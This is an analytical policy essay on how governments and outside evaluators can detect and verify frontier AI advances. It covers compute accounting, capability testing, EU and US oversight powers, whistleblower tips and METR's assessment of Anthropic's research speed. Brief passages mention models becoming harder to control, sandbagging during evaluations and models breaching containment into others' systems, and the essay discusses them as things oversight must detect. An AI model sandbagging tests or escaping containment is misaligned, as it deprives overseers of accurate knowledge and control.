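
Outsiders can sometimes learn of an advance without speaking to anyone in the company. Their evidence is strongest when a developer publishes its methods. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a US congressional commission on relations with China, finds that China's leading laboratories have been unusually open about their models, with some exceptions. A regulator can have its own experts read developers' papers and repeat the cheaper experiments.

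Published evidence is useful only if someone recognises its importance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the model's capability and efficiency shocked investors and contributed to Nvidia's largest single-day loss in market value. Yet Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that keen analysts had followed the company's early work and that AI scientists around the world knew some of its methods. Participants in the wider American debate still missed it. The importance of DeepSeek's work is easier to see in hindsight, because many laboratories publish promising methods and most don't have a comparable effect. A government wanting earlier warning would have needed a way to distinguish DeepSeek's work from that of other laboratories.

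Once a model is available to download, outsiders can test it. The US government's CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. Its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and below those of newer American models. This gives officials a measured comparison instead of a developer's claim. But better elicitation could raise the score, and the test doesn't show how much compute Z.ai used to train the model.

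Outsiders could cover far more models by using developers' own published tests, but many companies publish few. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026, The Indian Express reported. Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. They counted results on matters such as harmful output, privacy and dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model.

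This is good evidence that the public record is thin, but weaker evidence that the companies don't test. They could have tested privately, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a government-affiliated institute that has run safety tests with industry since 2024. The count also weights minor and flagship releases equally, and SemiAnalysis provided no comparable figure for American companies. For early warning, the more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. Anyone relying on such documents would have very little evidence about the abilities that matter most.

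Benchmarks provide some of the missing evidence, since outsiders can run many of them on any model they can access. A small model that suddenly matches a much larger one suggests a more efficient training method. It could also mean that the developer trained the model on the test questions or copied the larger model's answers. Testing the model on new questions can help rule out training on the test questions, but not copying from the larger model.

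Prices are harder to interpret. If a company cuts the price of using a model by three-quarters, it may have found a cheaper way to run the model, bought better chips or decided to lose money to win customers. Even if the model has become cheaper to run, training may not have. A price cut alone is therefore poor evidence of what changed, though it gives an oversight body a reason to ask the company.

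Data centres are easier to see. Barnett writes that most of the world's AI computing power is concentrated in relatively few large sites. Suppose observers estimate from satellite images and electricity permits that a site has 150 megawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site can power 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Belfield's comparison, those chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the most that a training run of that length could use there.

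The actual run might be much smaller, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. It could also be larger if the company linked several sites. Observers also can't see the algorithms, so they couldn't detect the quarter-compute method, which would leave the building looking the same. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 in a year, the range Barnett cites, a run of the estimated size could match one that would have needed between 9 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ operations a year earlier.

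Barnett warns that smuggled chips may be missing from financial and supply-chain data and that states may keep other chips at military sites. Observing construction is therefore a good way to learn that a large training run is possible, but it provides poor evidence that nobody is conducting one. It is even less useful for finding out who is using a finished model, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

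### How the Axios report reached the public

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many employees considered too powerful to release safely. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that the models reportedly outperformed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, but had become harder to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones.

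Journalists could accept a report that no whistleblower statute clearly protects. They didn't need evidence of a violation or of a danger to more than 50 people, and they could promise not to name their sources. But the published account gave officials little to check. It contained no set of test scores that a regulator could use to calculate how far ahead the internal models were.

Members of Congress reacted to the same article the public read. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quoted Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". His statement suggests that the employees' concerns had not reached him through a government channel, though some officials may have known more in private.

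The companies' replies supported part of the story. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety. Neither announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released two new models for professional use a week earlier. The replies are evidence that the companies were taking precautions, but they don't show how capable the unreleased models are.

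Stronger evidence came from mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Mathlib, its mathematical library, said they had formally verified the result. Outsiders therefore don't have to trust Anthropic that the proof is correct, but they do have to rely on the company to know how much of it the model produced, how many attempts it took and how much Alpöge helped. An official who saw the proof would have had a good reason to ask about the model before the Axios report appeared.

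A news report with many sources can seem more certain than it is. If ten employees heard about a test at the same meeting, their accounts all describe a single result. An oversight body would want to know which of them had run the test or seen its data, but journalists who promised them anonymity can't say.

### Sorting a thousand tips

If it were easier to report advances confidentially, an oversight body would get more true reports and many more mistaken ones. Suppose 1,000 tips arrive in a year and 20 concern a real advance. Staff's first check flags 80% of the real tips and 10% of the rest. That is 16 real tips and 98 mistaken ones, so only 14% of the flagged tips are real. Although the check is fairly accurate, most flagged tips are mistaken because so few of the tips that arrive are real.

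A second, independent check with the same error rates can improve this in two ways. The body can pursue only tips that pass both checks, or it can have both teams read every tip and pursue any that either team flags. The figures below are averages.

| Rule for pursuing a tip | Real tips pursued | Mistaken tips pursued | Share of pursued tips that are real | Real advances missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
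| First check flags it | 16 | 98 | 14% | 20% |
| Both checks flag it | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% | 36% |
| Either check flags it | 19.2 | 186.2 | 9% | 4% |

Requiring both checks makes an investigation much more likely to find something but misses more than a third of the real advances. Pursuing every tip that passes the first check takes about 91 more investigations and finds 3.2 more advances, or roughly 29 investigations per additional advance. At the $8,000 to $80,000 per report implied by O'Brien and colleagues' proposed budget, each additional advance would cost about $230,000 to $2.3 million. That could be cheap for an advance that makes a national threshold obsolete but expensive for one the developer has to report next week anyway.

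A body should therefore accept more false alarms when its next step is private and takes little effort. If that step is a short question to a company, the body can reasonably act on a tip that either team flags. If it is a formal investigation, the body should usually wait until both teams flag the tip, because a mistaken investigation wastes the company's time and could expose its secrets. The body should be less strict when waiting could cause harm that can't be undone. For example, a tip that a company will publish a dangerous model's weights tomorrow warrants a call today, even if the tip is probably wrong.

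The source of a tip also matters. If 20% of employees' tips were real, instead of 2%, then 67% of those flagged by the same first check would be real. Mixing employees' tips with messages from the general public would hide that difference. The body could keep separate queues, pursuing employees' tips after one check but requiring a second for anonymous messages from people with no apparent connection to a developer.

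All of this assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both teams look for benchmark scores, both will probably dismiss an engineer who reports a cheaper training method but has no finished model to test. If the second team always agreed with the first, the share of real tips would stay at 14%. The checks would be more independent if one team assessed the technical claim and the other assessed the source's access and record.

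Staff may also miss fewer advances when several people report the same one. If two people report an advance independently, and each report has a 36% chance of failing the stricter process, both will fail only about 13% of the time. An employee's message and an outsider's analysis of a released model are more likely to be independent than two messages from the same team. But staff have to recognise that the reports concern the same advance, which can be difficult if the engineer describes a training method and the outsider sees only a surprisingly good small model.

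The body will also have difficulty measuring its own error rates. In the example, the first check rejects 886 tips, of which four are real. If supervisors reviewed 50 rejected tips at random, they would find none of the four about 80% of the time and could wrongly conclude that the check was missing nothing. They could learn more by rewriting old cases as new tips and mixing them in with real ones, since they would already know the right answers. But this would measure how well staff recognise known kinds of advance, and an early-report channel also has to catch the first advance of a new kind.

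## What an oversight body can check, claim by claim

How an oversight body checks a tip or a developer's notice depends on what is being claimed. Testers can try out an ability that a model is supposed to have, but checking the size of a training run is closer to auditing accounts. No test of a model will reveal what its developer left out of a report. These checks all depend on access, which officials get only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

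### Powers to ask, test and intervene

The EU has the broadest powers in force. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the model's technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a precise question from the AI Office puts more pressure on a company than a general invitation to report.

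Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, when the documents aren't enough to assess compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, or by further technical means, including source code. With API access alone, testers can see how a model answers but not how the company trained it.

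Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first discuss the matter with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A qualified alert can lead to the use of any of these powers, according to the European Commission's text of Article 90.

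Article 91 is the Commission's most useful power for getting information about the quarter-compute method once a company sells a model trained with it in the EU. If the company has used the method only in internal experiments, the Commission would have to explain why it needs the information to assess compliance, and the company could contest that explanation.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but members of Congress have proposed three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The three bills differ mainly in who does the testing.

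| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Testers | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Tests before internal or external deployment, against standards set by the government | A licence before release | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards |
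| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised by Trahan in November |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to December 2. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trahan also released her summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, but the bill text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

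The SAFE AI Act has the best arrangement of the three for early warning. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff began using it, whereas a licence for release could come after months of internal use. Evaluators who work inside a company would also hear about things that no form covers. But they might come to share the company's assumptions, and the government would have to compete with the companies to hire them. Independent organisations could spread scarce experts across several developers, but they might be reluctant to upset the companies they depend on for work.

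How often testers visit matters as much as who employs them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, describes an annual independent audit for developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Claude Mythos Preview went from internal use to public announcement in 42 days, and a period that short could easily fall between two annual audits.

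An earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, was more explicit about access. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the Energy Department code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. With the weights, officials could run a model on their own computers and attach their own tools. They would also have to protect the weights from theft by hostile states.

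The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. For these limits to have much effect, CAISI would need to be able to measure that growth. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. If the act became law on March 1, 2027, those measures would start around September 1, 2028.

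Outside auditors may arrive sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September also provides for external auditors, but AP describes it as voluntary. Companies that choose their own auditors may also try to control what the auditors see.

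### Whether a model can do a task

Suppose an employee tells officials that an unreleased model can break into a company's network without human help. To check this, testers need the model, the tools it would normally use, a realistic network and a clear definition of success. They then run the model many times and count how often it succeeds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind on December 1, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the test, called Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, the latter in just over five hours without human assistance. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it.

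AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A success shows that a model has at least the ability the task requires, but another team with better prompts or more computing power might get better results from it. AISI also believed that the models' capabilities probably exceed what it had reported, because the models had carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before.

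The danger to real companies could be lower than this result suggests. The simulated network had no human defenders, who might notice an intruder within five hours. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Removing safeguards is the right way to measure ability, because they can fail or be removed by someone who steals the model, but an ordinary customer would find it harder to get the same result.

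Zero Energy also shows how quickly officials can run out of tests. A test that models solve on first use can't show how much further their abilities go, and AISI would need months to build a harder one of similar complexity. A body that starts designing a test when the tip arrives will probably finish after the model's release, so it needs a reserve of tests that no current model can pass.

Repeated runs matter most when a model fails. One success in a fair test proves the model can do the task at least sometimes. If it fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, the limit falls to about 3%. Even 3% isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can try many times.

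Both limits assume that the model was trying. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists refusal and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among the possible causes of a low score. Testers can avoid most refusals by using a version of the model without safeguards. Sandbagging is harder to rule out. To check for it, testers can train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or look for an unexplained gap between its results on dangerous tasks and on harmless ones that need the same skills.

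Such comparisons may become less reliable if models become harder to understand, because a tester who can't tell why a model failed can't safely conclude that it lacks the ability. Supporters of regulation told AP that models are revealing less about their internal reasoning as they do more work on their own. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, said it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

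Scores can also be too high. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the developer's prompt may contain hints that a real user wouldn't have. The Frontier Model Forum advises checking the training data for test questions and varying the prompts. Officials can go further by writing new tasks and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three levels of assessment. The quickest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that testers have already assessed. The next checks for a particular skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most demanding simulates a large part of an attack. An oversight body could use benchmarks to decide which claims to put through the slower tests, though old benchmarks may miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer.

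### When the tools improve and the model doesn't

A correct test result can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that don't come from the underlying model "non-model gains". They argue that these gains weaken any oversight that relies mostly on testing models before release.

Some of these gains come from spending more computation on each answer. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In another, a new way of combining many attempts let a model with only four billion parameters match larger reasoning models. A regulator that had tested the small model with one attempt per question would have badly underestimated what it could do.

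Better tools can have the same effect. Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day vulnerability. Other groups have since built systems that find software flaws using models they did not train. Once the design of such a system is public, anyone with access to a suitable model can copy it, so the advance spreads without anyone stealing model weights.

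Goemans and colleagues also consider what happens when someone combines a model with restricted material, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. The developer can't test for this because it doesn't have the material. A government body might have it, so this is one of the few cases where an official could discover an ability before the company that built the model. Goemans and colleagues admit that the gains from such material would be hard to estimate.

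One proposed remedy is for testers to estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. They might test a model with budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per attempt. If it succeeds in 5%, 20% and 45% of attempts, its performance is still rising at the highest budget, so officials know that a richer attacker could probably do better. If the results are 5%, 20% and 21%, more money alone seems unlikely to help much, though better tools still might.

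Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators paid more attention to companies that build on its models and less to the models themselves. But the paper does not call for replacing model testing, and its examples of outsiders improving models support the narrower claim that test results go out of date. An oversight body should therefore record the tools, budget and date with each score, and repeat important tests when better tools appear.

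### Whether a run used the declared compute

A company's declaration of training compute is easier to check than a model's abilities because officials can calculate it in two ways. The first calculation uses the design of the model. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

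6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second uses the hardware. Suppose the company trained the model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 65 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieved 40% of their maximum speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 65 × 86,400 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The agreement is informative because the two estimates draw on different records. The first uses the sizes of the model and dataset, which researchers know, while the second uses the number of busy chips and how long they ran, which data centre staff know. If the company had declared only five trillion tokens, the first estimate would have been 1.5 × 10²⁵, a third of the second.

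Utilisation, taken here as 40%, is usually the most uncertain input. A true figure between 30% and 50% would give a hardware estimate between 3.4 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵, still above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The run would drop below the EU threshold only if utilisation were under 9%, and would pass the American one only if it were above 89%. For a run declared at 9.5 × 10²⁵, the same uncertainty would leave officials unsure whether the state laws applied.

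A company could defeat the check by falsifying both sets of inputs. On the same chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for a model of this size would take about 145 days and 33 trillion tokens. If the company declared 65 days and 15 trillion tokens, the two estimates would agree on the same false total. Officials would need evidence that the company can't easily rewrite, such as electricity records. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw about 30 megawatts, and 80 more days at that level would show up on the bills. The company could still claim that it used the chips to serve customers on those days, but officials could compare that claim with its sales.

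Smaller false inputs can also distort the estimates. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the first calculation should count only those. A company could understate that number. Chips can often run about twice as fast at lower precision, so a company that used lower precision but reported the higher-precision speed would halve the second estimate. Officials with the weights and the training code can check both directly.

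An honest company may get the total wrong because it is unclear what counts toward it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, uses a lot of computation that the simple formula misses. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a model's total included its original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the company later put 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into such modifications, the model's total would reach 1.05 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold, even though neither stage did so alone.

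The same records can help check a threshold set in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and also earned enough, Broadband Breakfast reports. The run above used 31.2 million chip-hours, so it would exceed the cost threshold if a chip rented for more than about $3.21 an hour. Officials could dispute the rental price even if they agreed on the compute.

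### Whether a new method saves what its developer claims

A claim that a method cuts the compute needed for training to a quarter is a comparison between two training runs. To check it, officials need to know how much compute the old and new methods each take to reach the same level of performance. They could hardly afford to measure this at full size, because a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $208 million at $3 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above.

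Officials can instead repeat the comparison with small models. Suppose they train models with the old method at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, then find how much compute the new method needs to match each one. The six final runs would cost about $290,000, not counting the trial runs needed to find the right settings.

| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|
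| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.3-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.0-fold |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | 4.0-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, if the trend continues | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.0-fold |

The company's claim of a fourfold saving is true at the largest size tested. But the saving falls by about a fifth each time compute rises tenfold, so it would be only twofold at the size of a frontier model. This could happen if the method mainly helped with something that large models already do well. Another method might save the same proportion at every size, or more as models grew.

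The last row of the table is much less certain than the others. If the savings at 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP each have a typical error of 10%, and officials extend a line through those two points to 10²⁶, the error grows to about 30%. The saving at that scale could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.7-fold, even if the trend holds exactly. To keep covering the same models, a legislature would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to somewhere between 3.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵. Officials could say with some confidence that the threshold was out of date, but not what the new number should be.

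A weak baseline can exaggerate a compute saving at any scale. The company may have spent months tuning the new method and only a day tuning the old one, or it may have chosen an old method that its competitors abandoned years ago. Officials can check for this by comparing the old method's results with those of open-weight models whose training compute is public. If the company's baseline needs twice as much compute as a well-known open model for the same performance, a claimed fourfold saving is only twofold when measured against the open model.

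Officials should also check what "the same performance" means. A model trained with the new method might match one trained with the old method at predicting text but do worse at programming. It might also have learned from a larger model's answers, in which case the claimed saving leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. Testing on a mix of new tasks that officials choose after training ends would make it harder to tailor the method to the test.

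Companies will be reluctant to hand over the method for this kind of replication. As a compromise, the company could run the experiments on its own computers while officials choose the sizes, monitor the chips and score the finished models. Officials would then learn how large the saving is without obtaining the method. But someone would still have to inspect the old method's code, since the company could deliberately slow it down.

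The best evidence at full size comes when the company uses the method in its next flagship model, which is too late for an early warning. A sensible oversight body would use the small runs to make a provisional decision, such as asking other developers whether they have found similar savings, and revise its estimate when the large run finishes.

### Whether anything is missing

A company can answer every question truthfully and still leave out the most important advance of the year, so its declaration can be correct without being complete. Officials can test correctness by examining the items declared, but to test completeness they have to search for items that should have been declared and weren't. If they find an undeclared training run, they know the declaration is incomplete, but they can't prove it is complete, however many searches turn up nothing.

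For large training runs, the most promising method is to account for every chip. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports on a 90-day period, or 216 million chip-hours. It attributes 31 million to the training run above, 120 million to serving customers, 50 million to experiments and 10 million to maintenance. That leaves about five million, or 2%, unexplained.

The 2% gap would be unremarkable in most audits, but here it could supply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the 2.5 × 10²⁴ used to train the small model in the earlier example. The company could hide far more under "experiments", a category large enough for 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be harder to hide because it needs 69 million chip-hours, more than the experiments, the maintenance and the gap combined. The company would have to disguise part of it as customer use, which officials could compare with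 billing records.

This accounting works only if officials know about all the chips. A company could rent some from a foreign data centre or use a subsidiary's. Officials can ask chip sellers and cloud providers for their own records, which makes a lie harder to maintain because more companies would have to take part.

A new training method is much harder to find this way, since it may consist of a few lines of code that researchers tested in runs too small to notice. Suppose a company has records of 5,000 experiments, and ten of them reveal important advances it hasn't declared. If officials read 100 records chosen at random, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to read about 1,300. If only one record revealed such an advance, they would have to read 4,750 for the same chance of seeing it.

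The oversight body would still need to recognise the advance when it saw it, and the company might not have recognised it either. Researchers sometimes understand only later that a modest result in a small model was the start of something important, so a company can honestly but wrongly declare that it has nothing else to report.

Officials can do better by replacing that declaration with narrower ones. For example, they can ask a company to confirm that it has done no other training run above 10²⁵ FLOP since January, that it has tested no method that at least halves the compute needed to reach a given score, and that no model in internal use scores higher than the one it has declared. They can check the first answer against the chip accounts, the second against a sample of experiments, and the third against records of which models staff use. They could also interview employees about all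 three. A company can be fined for giving incomplete information under Article 91 of the AI Act, so its lawyers have a reason to look for the answer instead of guessing.

The AI Office's request to OpenAI and Anthropic for a list of containment breaches was similarly narrow. Officials can check each listed case against the company's logs. They can look for unlisted cases by comparing the list with reports from organisations whose systems the models entered. They would still miss a breach that neither the company nor the victim noticed.

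The table below assumes that a company gives officials the access described and that the officials have the skill to use it. The confidence levels are rough judgements.

| Claim | Access required | Achievable confidence |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do X | The model, its usual tools and a version without safeguards | High, if it succeeds repeatedly on new tasks |
| This model can't do X | The same, with large budgets and permission to train the model further | Low to moderate, and lower as tools improve |
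| This run used N FLOP | Model size, token count, training code, chip logs and electricity records | High within a factor of two; low if all the figures come from the company's own summary |
| This method cuts training cost k-fold | The code, or supervised runs with and without the method | High at the sizes tested; low to moderate at 1,000 times the compute |
| There is no other large training run | A full inventory of chips, with records from sellers, cloud providers and customers | Moderate to high |
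| There is nothing else to report | All of the above, plus experiment records and interviews with staff | Low |

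## Outside evaluators checking the pace of research at Anthropic

To judge how fast a company's research is moving, an oversight body has to compare years of work, most of it unpublished, and work out why the later years went faster. Examining one model or training run isn't enough. METR attempted this comparison at Anthropic in the assessment it published on November 5, 2026. METR had more cooperation than most regulators could expect, so an official doing the same work would likely face at least the same difficulties.

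### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, for a total of about 28 person-weeks. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

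Anthropic also showed METR its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research, along with its forecasts for future models. An evaluator can later compare such forecasts with the results.

Anthropic asked for the assessment. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He also said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

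Before seeing the data, METR thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in compute. This makes it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for. Its members still disagreed about the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and most, but not all, of them estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed.

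### How METR estimated the speedup

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the models' scores rose before and after October 2025. If the scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, research acceleration would be 1.9.

The calculation is simple but sensitive to the scores of a few recent models. Suppose five models finished training at three-month intervals and their scores lie exactly on a line that rises by 19 points a year. If the last model had scored three points lower, the best-fitting line would rise by only 16.6 points a year, and the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. METR included three unreleased models, two of which finished training while METR was at Anthropic.

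METR's results varied with the models it included and with how it did the analysis.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

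The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis, not the possibility that METR chose the wrong analysis. The second row shows that this choice matters a great deal. At 1.1 Anthropic would have hardly accelerated, while at 2.9 it would be making almost three years of progress in one year.

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gave for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look like a bigger change than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In that case the competitors' scores could be the misleading ones, and 1.9 could be the better guide to Anthropic.

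METR's central estimate could be too high for other reasons. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and a model can improve faster at those than at open-ended work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In the example above, raising the earlier rate from 10 to 12 points a year would cut the estimate from 1.9 to 1.6. On the other hand, METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

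The estimate is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on the measured tasks. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the speedup, so a government shouldn't write the number 1.9 into a rule. An official deciding how often to review a compute threshold could still use the estimate, because even at 1.3, the lower end of METR's overall range, a review planned for every 12 months should happen about every nine.

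The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders who looked only at released models could have argued this, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes 1.9 years of progress in a year, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 years. Without the other causes, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.7 times its earlier speed.

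METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other explanations, starting with compute. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth in compute can't easily explain a change of pace. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the index, a company that increases its compute tenfold every two years will improve at a constant rate. It will speed up only if its compute starts to grow faster. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

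80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that more hiring, new data or a large research breakthrough could have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI probably did play a large part in late 2025.

An argument by elimination is unreliable if it omits a possible cause. A series of small training improvements by human researchers could also produce lasting acceleration, and an evaluator might not recognise it as a separate cause. METR may well have examined this possibility, but readers can't tell because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

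Anthropic's employees described a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

Infobae explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what they mean. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, the researcher finishes the same work only 1.8 times as fast. Employees may also count work they would never have done without AI, such as an extra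 chart that made no difference to the next model.

The polls are of some use, since a doubling in a few months suggests that something changed even if the reported level is wrong. But the respondents may have changed too, if the keenest users were the first to try the new model. An oversight body that relied on such polls should ask the same people the same question each time and compare their answers with how quickly their projects finish.

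METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no significant ones, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of several possible obstacles changed more than once as it received more detailed information. An official who received only the first set of documents might have reached a different conclusion and had no reason to doubt it.

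### What readers can't check

METR did its own analysis of the benchmark data and compared it with the compute records and the interviews. But its access was restricted, and the internal scores came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had recorded a score wrongly or left out a weak model, the estimate would have been wrong. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did either. Still, with the access it had, METR could more easily test whether the evidence supported a conclusion than prove that it had seen all the evidence.

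Readers have to trust both Anthropic and METR. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything in the published report that wasn't already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

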